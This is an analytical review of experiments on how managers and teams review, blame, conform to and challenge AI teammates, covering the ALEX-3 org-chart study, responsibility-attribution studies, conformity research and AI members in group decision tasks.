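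The results looked very different among managers who had said in the earlier survey that their firm lists AI agents on its charts. The table shows the effect of describing the author as ALEX-3 instead of a tool.

| Outcome | All managers | Firms that do not list AI | Firms that list AI | Tool average in firms that list AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.003 | +0.015 | −0.069 | 0.44 |
| Share of errors caught (percentage points) | −0.3 | +1.5 | −7.1 | 37% |
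| Asked for further review at a possible cost (percentage points) | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22.1 | 50% |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself (points out of 100) | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 | 51 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI (points out of 100) | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 | 19 |

In firms that list AI, the F1 score fell by about 16%, and the number of managers asking for another review rose by 44%. But even the managers who thought a tool had drafted the documents caught only 37% of the errors in 20 minutes. As with the teachers, the general failure to catch errors was much larger than the effect of the label.

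The average result may understate the effect of the label, because some managers did not take it in. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the documents, about a quarter of managers in the tool and human groups answered wrongly, compared with about one in nine in the ALEX-3 group.

### Did managers check the human employee's work more carefully?

Managers as a whole checked ALEX-3's documents about as well as Alex's. The average F1 scores were within 0.002 of each other, though the standard errors are consistent with a true difference of up to about 0.04 in either direction, or 8% of the average score. This is one of the most direct tests of whether people check an AI teammate's work less than a colleague's.

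In firms that list AI, managers did worse with ALEX-3's documents than with Alex's. Working back from the paper's published figures gives an F1 score roughly 0.08 lower for ALEX-3's documents, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.16 lower. This suggests that managers in these firms checked the AI teammate's work less well, though the interval only narrowly excludes zero. The paper's charts show the AI label lowering the score by 0.07 and the human label raising it by 0.05, but adding these to get 0.12 exaggerates the gap because the two estimates come from separate statistical models, each of which uses the other group to help set its baseline.

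The paper also reports a formal test against the human employee. Its key figure, −0.084, is the same as in the comparison with the tool because the researchers fitted the same model twice and changed only the reference group. So the second test adds no independent evidence.

Many press reports left out these distinctions. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee "rather than a chatbot". That is the right comparison, but the article leaves out that the result held only in some firms. Rogelberg describes all three groups, then reports that the AI employee group found fewer errors without saying fewer than whom. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by BCG, one of the firms behind the research, also gives the 18% as a general result. A reader could easily conclude that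 managers in general check AI employees less than human ones, which the experiment did not find.

*Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) and *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) report that the effect was limited to firms that list AI. Both add that managers checked the human employee's work most carefully. That may be true in those firms, but not in the sample as a whole.

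### How much weight can the subgroup bear?

If 23% of the managers in the experiment worked at firms that list AI, as in the survey, the subgroup had about 187 people, or 62 in each of the three groups. Only managers who submitted their documents have an F1 score, which leaves about 55 per group. An experiment of that size would detect a true drop of 0.07 only about four times in ten. Significant effects in small samples also tend to be overestimates, because only a large estimate reaches significance.

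The charts in the paper show 90% intervals, which are about 16% narrower than the usual 95% ones. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the 95% interval for the change in F1 at about −0.14 to 0.00. Some of this estimate's precision comes from the human group, because the model assumes that working at a firm that lists AI makes the same difference to managers who think they are reviewing a tool's work and to those who think they are reviewing a person's. Without that assumption, the drop would be nearer 0.06, with an interval from about −0.13 to 0.02.

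The increase in requests for further review is better supported. It differed between the two kinds of firm by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.7. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand, so it would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing several outcomes.

It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to compare these firms before they saw the data. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three groups, the main outcomes and an expected sample of about 790. It does not mention organisation charts, but the full analysis plan is not public. Heil discusses a later draft of the paper in a blog post, also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and notes that this split was not the main one the researchers had registered. The March draft calls it the "primary"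 analysis of differences between managers, which readers could easily mistake for a claim that the researchers had planned it as the main one.

The split still has some merit. The managers answered the question about charts before the experiment began, so the label could not have influenced their answers. Within the subgroup, assignment to read about ALEX-3 or the tool was still random. The researchers also had a reason to examine this subgroup, since an invented AI employee may seem more real to someone whose firm has AI employees. All the main results in the subgroup also fit the same explanation.

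It is hard to tell why these firms differ. Wiles and colleagues think that listing AI on a chart makes the idea of an AI employee credible, but the firms chose for themselves whether to list it. Managers at firms that list AI were more likely than other managers to work at companies with more than 10,000 employees (31% against 17%), were more junior, and were more likely to have bosses who encouraged them to use AI. Even when they believed that a tool had drafted the documents, they scored lower than managers elsewhere (0.44 against 0.49) and assigned more of the responsibility to the AI.

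Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, firm size or working in the technology industry could produce the same pattern, and none did. They didn't report the same check for seniority. The survey also can't confirm that the firms' charts list AI agents. The managers who said so were also more likely to say that their firm presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%), presents it as a teammate (51% against 24%) and discourages its use (18% against 9%). Large firms may well send mixed messages, but some of these managers may simply tend to answer yes to survey questions.

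Alternatively, these managers may have sensibly learned to check AI employees less because the ones at their own firms rarely make mistakes. Wiles told Dunham that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. The experiment can't show whether that assumption is wrong at real firms.

### Why the numbers keep changing

The 16% figure comes from a preliminary draft dated 13 March 2026. The 18% comes from an article the researchers then wrote for Harvard Business Review, which Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, dates to 6 May. Dunham describes a 1 July version of the paper that still has 16%, and Heil, writing on 28 November, gives 17% from a later draft with a new subtitle.

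These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Some may come from how the researchers measured error detection. The "18% fewer errors" figure seems to be a fall in the share of errors caught, while the 16% in the March draft is a fall in the F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account. In that draft, the share of errors caught fell by about 19%, from 37% to 30%.

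In the introduction to the Harvard Business Review article, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that humanizing AI can reduce the quality of review, but they don't limit this to firms that already list AI. That omission matters more than the exact percentage. Rogelberg also reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about being replaced and trusted their company's use of AI 10% less, but in the March draft, the experiment showed no significant effect on worries about job security. In the survey, both worry and lower trust were more common where leaders present AI as a teammate, but this correlation cannot show that the label caused either.

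The March draft also almost certainly misdates the research by a year. It dates the survey and the experiment to January 2025, but the trial's registration dates the experiment to 9–16 January 2026, and the ethics board didn't approve the research until December 2025.

### Passing the work on

After the review, Wiles and colleagues asked managers to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their leaders. In firms that list AI, managers kept about 42 points for themselves when the author was ALEX-3, compared with 51 when it was a tool. They gave the AI about 27 points, compared with 19. For both figures, the difference between firms that list AI and firms that don't was significant only at the 10% level.

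Wiles told Dunham that someone who finds an error in a spreadsheet thinks they made a mistake, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may decide that Steve made it. Some managers already talk this way. One told the researchers about an AI agent at their firm called Kevin, and Krass reports that when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for people holding the AI responsible when only a human can face the consequences, such as losing a bonus or a job.

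Managers may have checked less because they felt less responsible. In the flight simulator experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility also made more errors. But Wiles and colleagues asked about responsibility after the review, so, as with the teachers' ratings of the grader, the influence could run the other way, with managers feeling less responsible because they had checked less.

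The requests for further review (escalation) are also hard to interpret. When asking carried no penalty, 98% of managers in the tool group at firms that don't list AI wanted another reviewer. The researchers therefore tied the requests to reward tickets. A manager who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. A manager who didn't ask kept the tickets they had.

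Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the extra requests amount to "passing the buck". But under these rules, asking was usually the right choice, because most managers caught fewer than half of the errors. The paper's tables show that in firms that list AI, the share of managers who correctly decided whether to escalate rose from about 51% with the tool to about 68% with ALEX-3. So managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents checked them less well but were better at deciding when the work needed another reader.

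Heil quotes a less flattering explanation from the later draft, which compares the pattern to a game of hot potato. Asking for another review puts on record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may protect them if someone later finds an error. The experiment can't separate this motive from honest doubt. It also ended before anyone did the extra reviews, so it can't show whether more errors would have reached the final documents.

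### When people take more of the blame

Another set of experiments appears to show the opposite shift in responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) describes four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. People read about a two-member bank team that processed loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story left out which member was at fault. The team was a person and an AI in some versions and two people in others.

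When participants imagined themselves in the team, they took more responsibility if their partner was an AI. They gave themselves 48 points out of 100 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one in the first study, 59 and 48 in the third, and 56 and 45 in the fourth. Participants also held other people more responsible for mistakes made with an AI partner than for those made with a human one. In the second study, they did so for both serious wrongdoing (66 against 51) and a minor filing error (65 against 54).

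Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by humans, so they expect its human partner to question or overrule it. The data did not support two other explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's sense of worth and that people think an AI lacks a mind. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which used imagined mistakes.

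These results conflict with those of Wiles and colleagues less than they seem to. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, while the nine-point fall came from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. In the organisation chart experiment, managers overall kept about 58 points of responsibility for themselves when the author was an AI, ALEX-3, and 56 when it was a person, Alex. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the bank studies. Managers took less responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for Alex's only in firms that list AI.

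Perceived autonomy might also explain this exception. If people blame an AI less because they see it as acting within narrow limits, then giving it a job title and a place on the org chart could make it seem freer to act, and so easier to blame. Nobody has tested this by varying an AI's formal status and measuring how autonomous people think it is.

The bank studies can't show that people who feel more responsible check more, because participants judged a mistake that had already happened and were given nothing to review. Someone might sincerely accept the blame for an AI's bad loan decision and still approve the next one without reading it.

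### A more human AI can have less influence

Giving an AI a job is also different from making it seem human. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, in which people generally liked humanlike agents more but followed them less.

In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less they changed their answers. In the second, they talked through moral choices with a voice agent, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges for a meal. They liked the humanlike voice better but listened more to the robotic one. The third was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Over time, people cooperated less with a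 humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. In the last, a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

Scott-Sharoni's explanation is automation bias: people see machines as more objective than humans, so an AI that seems more human loses some of that advantage. Consistent with this, Li, Lai and Wang found in a large meta-analysis that people accepted AI less when it looked or talked like a person. If the same holds at work, people might challenge a friendly AI analyst more than a plain one.

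The trivia result is weaker evidence than the others because it depends on how humanlike each person thought the AI was. People who already distrusted the AI's answers might have noticed different things about it. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't measure challenge in the usual sense, since refusing to cooperate with an agent is different from finding a mistake in its work. None of these comparisons included a human adviser.

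### Is it the name, the job or the chart?

ALEX-3 combined three features that could each affect checking separately. Its name was humanlike, although the "3" made it less so, and it never spoke to anyone. Its role was that of a subordinate who drafts documents for a manager. It also had formal status through its place on the organisation chart.

The name alone probably didn't weaken the checking. Managers at firms that don't list AI read about the same ALEX-3 and did not check its work any less, and Scott-Sharoni's results suggest that human likeness should make people more resistant. The description of the role can't be the whole explanation either, because those managers also read that ALEX-3 appeared on the department's chart. If the subgroup result is real, it depends on something about working at a firm that lists AI, which could be the AI's formal status or any of the other ways in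 which those firms differ.

A firm that gives its AI a warm personality and a place on the organization chart might therefore find that staff argue more with what the AI tells them in conversation but check its documents less. Experiments on AI personas in group discussions test the first effect but not the second.

An experiment could separate the causes by varying them one at a time. Some managers would review the work of a tool called Steve, and others would review the work of an unnamed agent with a job description. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.07 in the F1 score, researchers would need about 140 managers on each side of a comparison, more than twice as many as in the subgroup. Testing whether the effect of a name depends on formal status would take about four times as many managers.

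Formal status is the hardest of the three to test, because an experimenter can't create it with a line in a prompt. A firm introducing an AI agent could test it by listing the agent on the organization charts of only half its departments, chosen at random, for a few months. It could then plant the same errors in the drafts that both groups of managers review during that time.

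## Do people go along with an AI's opinion as they do with other people's?

The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents worked alone and didn't hear a colleague's opinion of the drafts first. In a team, people often hear others' opinions before they give their own, and some change their answer to match, which psychologists call conformity. If people conform less to an AI teammate than to a human one, they should also challenge it more.

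### Lines on a card

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). He seated a student among six to eight others, and they all took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants agreed with the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did so on nearly every round.

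Participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time when one person contradicted them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did, and larger majorities added little. When one ally gave the right answer, participants made errors only a quarter as often. An AI teammate usually contributes one opinion, so it should be compared with a single colleague, who has very little influence on someone who can plainly see the answer.

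The effect seen in American students in the 1950s has also been found in Switzerland. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid people for correct answers, the rate fell only to 25%. People also went along with the group 38% of the time on political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power.

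### Two reasons to go along

When Asch interviewed his participants, some had concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Many suspected that the majority was mistaken but agreed with it anyway. Someone listening to the answers could not have told the two groups apart. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named the two motives informational and normative influence, terms psychologists still use. Informational influence is accepting what someone else says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what someone else expects, to gain approval and avoid alienation.

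Deutsch and Gerard separated the effect of social pressure from that of evidence by changing the social situation while keeping the evidence the same. Each student faced a unanimous wrong majority 24 times. Students made an average of 7.08 errors when they sat face to face with the others, and 5.92 when partitions hid them and they answered by pressing a button. Other students also answered from behind partitions, but the researchers told them that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. They made an average of 12.47 errors, even though each error hurt their group's chances. Seven of these 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, which nobody in the comparison group did.

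Deutsch and Gerard also make an early comment about machines in the paper. They accept that a person judging which of two lines is longer might change their mind if a measuring instrument they trust gives a different answer, but write that this "could hardly be called a normative influence".

That remark leads to two predictions about AI teammates. People should follow an AI that seems competent for the information it provides, just as they would follow an equally competent person. But they should find it easier to contradict the AI, because its disapproval has no consequences for them. The second prediction matters most when people already know the answer and only need the courage to give it. The first matters more when they are unsure, and an AI that seems more expert than a colleague could then influence them more than the colleague would, even though it exerts no social pressure.

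### A symptom and up to three advisers

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both kinds of influence. In their first study, 60 people imagined they were assistant physicians deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or diverticulitis, a disease of the bowel. They learned one symptom and saw diagnoses from one to three advisers, each described as a human or an AI clinician. The researchers told them that the symptom and each adviser pointed to the correct diagnosis 66.7% of the time. Participants chose a diagnosis, rated how likely it was to be correct, and earned small bonuses for correct diagnoses and accurate ratings.

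Because all the sources are equally accurate, the correct probability is easy to work out. A source that is right two times in three doubles the odds of the disease it points to. Zhong and colleagues let each source count for more or less than it should by giving it a weight. Leaving out a small constant for people's general preference for appendicitis, their model for two diseases, A and B, comes to:

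odds of A = 2^(own weight × symptom + human weight × human advisers + AI weight × AI advisers)

The symptom scores +1 if it points to A and −1 if it points to B. Each adviser is scored the same way, and the model adds up the scores for each kind of adviser. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have a weight of 1 for everything, so these weights, unlike the weight of advice, show whether people relied too much or too little on a source.

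On average, participants gave their own symptom a weight of 1.41, human advice 1.00 and AI advice 0.87, where 1 is the proper weight. The 95% interval for the AI weight runs from 0.67 to 1.07, so participants may not have underweighted AI advice. There is stronger evidence that they gave AI advice less weight than human advice (p = 0.007), because the same people judged both.

Suppose your symptom points to A and two advisers say B. The correct odds of A are 2^(1 − 2), or one to two, a probability of 33%. The fitted weights give odds of 2^(1.41 − 2.00) if the advisers are human, a probability of 40%, and 2^(1.41 − 1.74) if they are AIs, a probability of 44%. The same calculation works for one or three advisers.

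| Advisers who contradict your symptom | Correct probability of A | With human advisers | With AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 57% | 59% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 30% |

People held on to their own view too firmly when human or AI advisers disagreed with them, and slightly more firmly when the advisers were AI. The difference was two to five points, which would rarely change a decision. With either kind of adviser, an average participant would stick with the symptom if one adviser disagreed and abandon it if two did.

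The difference was larger in cases where human and AI advisers disagreed with each other. For example, people went with the symptom 69% of the time when one human adviser agreed with it and two AIs disagreed, but 57% of the time when one AI agreed and two humans disagreed. The evidence was evenly balanced in both cases. This comparison changes both the opponents and the ally, and Asch's results suggest that an ally can matter a great deal.

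### Was it social pressure?

Zhong and colleagues attribute the extra weight people gave human advice to normative influence, which they define as any additional weight given to one of two equally accurate sources, even without open social pressure. This definition is much broader than the one from 1955. The human clinicians in this experiment were entries in an imaginary medical record, so participants could not please or annoy them.

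There are at least two other explanations, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both. Participants may not have believed that the AI was as accurate as the humans. They may also have thought of several AI clinicians as a single system. The researchers described the advisers as independent, but people who know that two chatbots may run on the same model could reasonably doubt it. If the two AIs in the example were copies of each other, they would count as one opinion, the correct probability of A would be 50% instead of 33%, and participants would be right to give the AIs less weight.

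Zhong and colleagues also conclude that humans and AIs had equal informational influence, but their test was loose. To show that two effects are equivalent, researchers choose a margin they consider too small to matter and check whether the plausible range of differences fits inside it. Zhong and colleagues began with a margin of 0.425 standard deviations, then doubled it because a sample of this size can't estimate such a difference precisely. The range, from −0.197 to 0.068 on the model's scale, only just fits inside the doubled margin of ±0.204 and would not have fitted inside the original one. They say themselves that the test rules out only a large difference.

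In the second study, 50 people made similar diagnoses, but the sources varied in accuracy, which a bar chart showed in every case. The advisers were either three humans and one AI or three AIs and one human. The preference for human advice disappeared, with human and AI advice each weighted at 0.30 and the symptom at 0.72. When the majority was more accurate than the lone adviser, people followed it 75% of the time, whether it was human or AI. When it was less accurate, they followed human majorities 32% of the time and AI majorities 31%.

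One of the cases shows how little weight people gave to any advice. Three AIs, each 65% accurate, diagnose diverticulitis, while a human adviser and the symptom, each 55% accurate, point to appendicitis. The correct probability of diverticulitis is 81%, but the weights fitted to people's judgments give about 59%, again with the constant left out. The result is almost the same when the three advisers are human and the single one is an AI.

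Zhong and colleagues suggest that the charts drew people's attention to how accurate each adviser was and away from who it was. If so, that would be useful to employers, who could display an AI's record beside its work. But participants seem to have found the task confusing, since they chose a disease only 68% of the time even when the evidence made it 99% likely. They also gave little weight to any advice, which makes a preference for one kind harder to see. If they had favoured humans in the same proportion as in the first study, the weights given to human and AI advice would have differed by only about 0.04, which a study of 50 people could easily miss.

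### Agreeing aloud and disagreeing on paper

A better test of social pressure needs people who can see and hear each other. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, came closer to this with moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same unpopular answers. Others heard those answers from what they thought was an AI but was really a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. For some of these participants, the supposed AI also gave a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Everyone answered aloud and then filled in their own form.

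In the group video calls, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from what they wrote on the form, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave only answers. This is the clearest evidence that an AI exerts less normative influence than a human group. Many people told the group what it seemed to want to hear and gave their real opinion on the form, but hardly anyone did this with the AI. A participant who had heard the AI without reasons said in an interview, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

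The AI that gave reasons moved people about as much as the six humans did, with no significant difference. The AI that gave only answers influenced people least, and several of those who heard it dismissed it as poorly trained. People who heard the AI that gave reasons wrote down the same answers they had said aloud, so Venerina and colleagues conclude that they had really changed their minds. For a team that relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes, this is harder to deal with than polite silence. A private form or conversation afterwards can bring out objections people were afraid to raise, but it won't help if the AI has persuaded them.

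The comparison has a serious flaw because it compared six humans with one AI. In Asch's experiments, three opponents caused about nine times as many errors as one. The video call might have produced far less false agreement with a single colleague on the other end, and that one-to-one comparison is more relevant to someone reviewing one AI's work.

Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, asked 138 people in virtual reality to judge other people's moral character in front of a group of avatars. Participants changed their judgement to match the group 28% of the time, and it made no difference whether they believed that people or an AI controlled the avatars. Bocian and colleagues also cite an earlier virtual version of Asch's experiment that also found no difference.

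The avatars may have mattered more than whether a human or an AI supposedly controlled them. The avatars in the AI condition had bodies and sat in a group, while the AI in the moral dilemmas was only a robotic voice. Similarly, robots exerted little normative influence in earlier experiments, but more when they looked or behaved like people, according to a review in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). In that paper's own experiment, however, giving AI advisers a more human presentation did not increase the pressure to conform on average, and in the Georgia Tech experiments, people followed humanlike agents less. Giving an AI a persona might therefore make it harder to contradict, but the evidence is inconsistent.

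### Feeling less pressure but acting the same

Normative influence also affects how much people contribute to shared work. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied this with a public goods game, in which players can share money with their group or keep it. Each of the 236 participants played with two other people and a computer program, which the researchers presented as either a person or an AI.

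In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. If everyone gave everything, each player ended the round with 150 tokens. But each token a player gave returned only 0.375 tokens to that player, so anyone who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing. People keep contributing in such games partly because they sense that others are contributing and expect them to do the same.

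The AI label made almost no difference to contributions. People gave an estimated 0.4 fewer tokens when the fourth player was an AI, with a 90% interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. The whole interval is within the five-token margin the researchers treated as equivalent. In a survey afterwards, however, people with an AI in their group agreed less strongly that they had adjusted their behaviour to what the rest of the group expected (p = 0.031).

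So people may have felt slightly less pressure to align, but not acted on that feeling. The difference in feeling appeared in only one of eight survey questions about the group, so, as with the subgroups of teachers, it could easily be due to chance. Its size is also unclear. The paper reports a coefficient of −2.17, which would be enormous on a six-point scale. That number is what the test statistic would be for the reported p-value, so it may have been mislabeled.

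The game gave people little reason to treat the AI differently. They saw only the group's total, so they could not tell whether the AI gave a lot or nothing, and the other two players were human. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can see what each member does. An AI teammate whose drafts carry its name is much easier to single out. Holding back tokens also differs from telling a teammate that their figure is wrong.

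### When an AI's expertise counts for more

The clearest case of people following AI more than humans comes from Korea. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, asked 354 adults to make eight judgements, such as how many blue shapes an image contained, how long a person's arm was or how fast-paced an artwork seemed. After giving each answer, participants saw four opinions and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same opinions, but about half saw them beside ordinary Korean names and the rest beside the names and logos of well-known AI services.

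The researchers measured conformity by comparing the distance between a person's answer and the average opinion before and after the person saw the opinions:

conformity = (distance before − distance after) ÷ (distance before + distance after)

Someone who ignores the opinions scores zero, and someone who moves halfway towards them scores 0.33. Scores were about 0.05 higher for AI opinions than for human opinions (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10). If people moved halfway towards the human opinions, they would move about 55% of the way towards the AI's. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how credible participants found the opinions.

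People conformed more on questions with a measurable answer than on matters of interpretation, but Lee and colleagues found no significant evidence that this distinction affected how much more people conformed to the AI than to other people. In an exploratory comparison of the separate kinds of task, people conformed more to the AI only when counting shapes. It makes sense that people would expect a computer to count well but not to be better at judging a stranger's personality.

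This result seems to contradict the first study by Zhong and colleagues, in which AI advice had slightly less influence than human advice, but the two experiments gave people different information. The participants who played physicians read that humans and AIs were equally accurate, so they had little reason to think the AI was more expert. The Korean participants had to guess how accurate each was, and they were comparing famous AI services with strangers about whom they knew only a name.

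Lee and colleagues also asked people how lonely they were and how often others ignored or excluded them. The researchers expected exclusion to be linked mainly to conformity to humans, because agreeing with others is a way to reconnect with them. Instead, people who reported more exclusion conformed less to the AI, and exclusion had no clear relationship with conformity to humans. The same was true of loneliness. The researchers suggest that excluded people had little use for an adviser that could not offer them company.

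That explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat AI purely as a source of information, since lonely people need correct information as much as anyone. The researchers measured exclusion rather than causing it, so another difference between these people, such as general distrust, could explain the result. The human advisers were also only names and icons on a screen. If excluded people saw no chance of friendship with them either, the experiment can't show how they would treat a real colleague.

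An AI's expertise seems to outweigh its lack of social pressure mainly when people are uncertain. In the robot research that Tsuchiya and Baba review, people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but robots had more informational influence on uncertain ones, such as reading emotions. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a paper on students who resisted a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, summarises earlier work in which humans had more normative influence than computers and robots, but all three had similar informational influence.

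The lack of social pressure from an AI therefore probably does make people more willing to disagree with it, but mainly when they already have an answer they believe in. A manager who knows that the travel budget is too low should find it easier to say so to an AI than to the analyst at the next desk. But if the manager doesn't know, they have no objection to hold back, and whether they go along depends on who seems more likely to be right. A well-known AI with a fluent explanation may seem more reliable than a junior analyst.

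Several AIs that agree can be especially persuasive. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Each AI was right 70% of the time. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. When a single AI dissented, the pressure to conform fell, much as it did when one of Asch's students had an ally. The experiment had no human panel, so it can't show whether people would have resisted human advisers more. Agreement among AIs can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If three independent advisers who are each right two times in three agree, the odds that they are right are eight to one, but the odds are only two to one if the three are copies of one model under different names.

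## What happens to disagreement when an AI joins a group discussion?

In most conformity experiments, people learn what others think and then give their own answer. In a real discussion they also respond to one another, so an AI that joins in could change how readily people challenge both the AI and each other.

### Why groups need someone to object

Suppose three managers have to choose between two suppliers, North and South. North has two advantages, which all three managers know. South has three, but each manager knows only one, and each knows a different one. Every manager therefore knows two advantages of North and one of South. If they vote at the start of the meeting, North wins 3–0, although South is better by three advantages to two.

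They can find this out only by talking, and someone has to speak up for the supplier nobody prefers. If one manager mentions the advantage that only she knows, the other two see a tie. Everyone can see that South is the better choice only after all three have done this.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985, in a paper on how groups pool information. Groups usually do badly at it, and *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes three reasons. Groups spend more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows. Members bargain over their initial preferences instead of comparing what they know. They also trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it, and nobody else can confirm South's hidden advantage when one manager mentions it.

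An AI teammate might help with all three, because it can list the information it has regardless of what the group prefers. But the group still has to decide whether to believe that information.

### A chatbot on the hiring committee

Zercher and colleagues, from three German universities, tested this with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had up to 30 minutes to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. The researchers divided these 40 facts among the team members so that Gamma looked like the weakest candidate to each of them. Each member saw three strengths and three weaknesses for Gamma, but four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the other candidates.

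Some teams consisted of three people. In others, three people worked with Alex, a chatbot that had all 40 facts. In the rest, Alex replaced the third person and had only the 24 facts that person would have had. The researchers introduced Alex as "part of the team" but didn't tell anyone how much information it had. People talked face to face and typed questions to Alex on a laptop.

| | Three people | Three people and an AI with all the facts | Two people and an AI with one member's facts |
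|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Share of the unshared facts that teams mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's suggestion | – | 79% | 41% |
| Average number of times each person questioned the AI | – | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Teams with the fully informed Alex brought up twice as many of the facts that only one person knew. Among all-human teams, 92% chose a candidate whom at least one member had preferred before the discussion. With the fully informed Alex, the final choice no longer depended on whether anyone had initially preferred the candidate Gamma.

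This result is probably due more to the team having an expert than to that expert being an AI. Once one member has all 40 facts, the team only has to believe that member. A human colleague with the same facts might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

Replacing a person with the partly informed Alex comes much closer to comparing a human with an AI teammate, because the same facts were spread across three members in both conditions. The two groups of teams did equally badly, scoring barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Of the 15 teams in these conditions that correctly chose Gamma, 14 had a member who already favoured Gamma before the discussion. Teams without such a member almost never chose correctly.

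Teams with the partly informed Alex discussed the facts given only to Alex more than the facts given to only one human. Compared with teams that had the fully informed version, they questioned Alex more, had to ask it to repeat its information more often, and trusted it slightly less (3.21 out of 5, against 3.47). This extra attention didn't improve their decisions, and most teams went back to their initial preference. Zercher and colleagues think this happened because nobody could confirm the facts that only Alex had. In the video recordings, teams often seemed more surprised by a new fact from Alex than by one from a person.

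The teams had good reason to question this version of Alex, since its limited facts always led it to suggest the wrong candidate. More than half rejected the AI's suggestion. But its facts were true, and any team that dismissed them along with the suggestion lost information it needed to identify Gamma.

Encouragingly, people challenged Alex more when its advice was worse, even though nobody had told them how much it knew. But the experiment can't show whether Alex faced more or less challenge than a human teammate would have, because the researchers counted only the questions people raised about Alex's answers. They had recordings of all-human teams in which a person held the same facts as the partly informed Alex, but didn't count how often the others questioned that person. Alex also ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and participants in both AI conditions saw it more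 as a tool than as a team member.

### Does an AI crowd out the people?

Alex mostly waited for people to type to it. Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied a more talkative AI in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, by the consultant Graffius (2026), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers compared 16 teams of two students and an AI peer called Clever Lamarr with 17 teams of three students. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes and received new information partway through.

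Clever Lamarr, an AI teammate, talked the most but contributed the least new information. Students in its teams responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued students felt. These effects appeared early in the session.

The study measured the AI's social effects, not how much anyone challenged it. Its main method, Group Communication Analysis, measures how closely the content of each message relates to earlier ones, so "you're wrong about the rope" could score as just as responsive as "you're right about the rope". The students may have ignored Clever Lamarr, argued with it or accepted everything it wrote. The study also lacked a strong measure of how good the teams' decisions were, so it can't show whether the lost conversation between humans did any harm.

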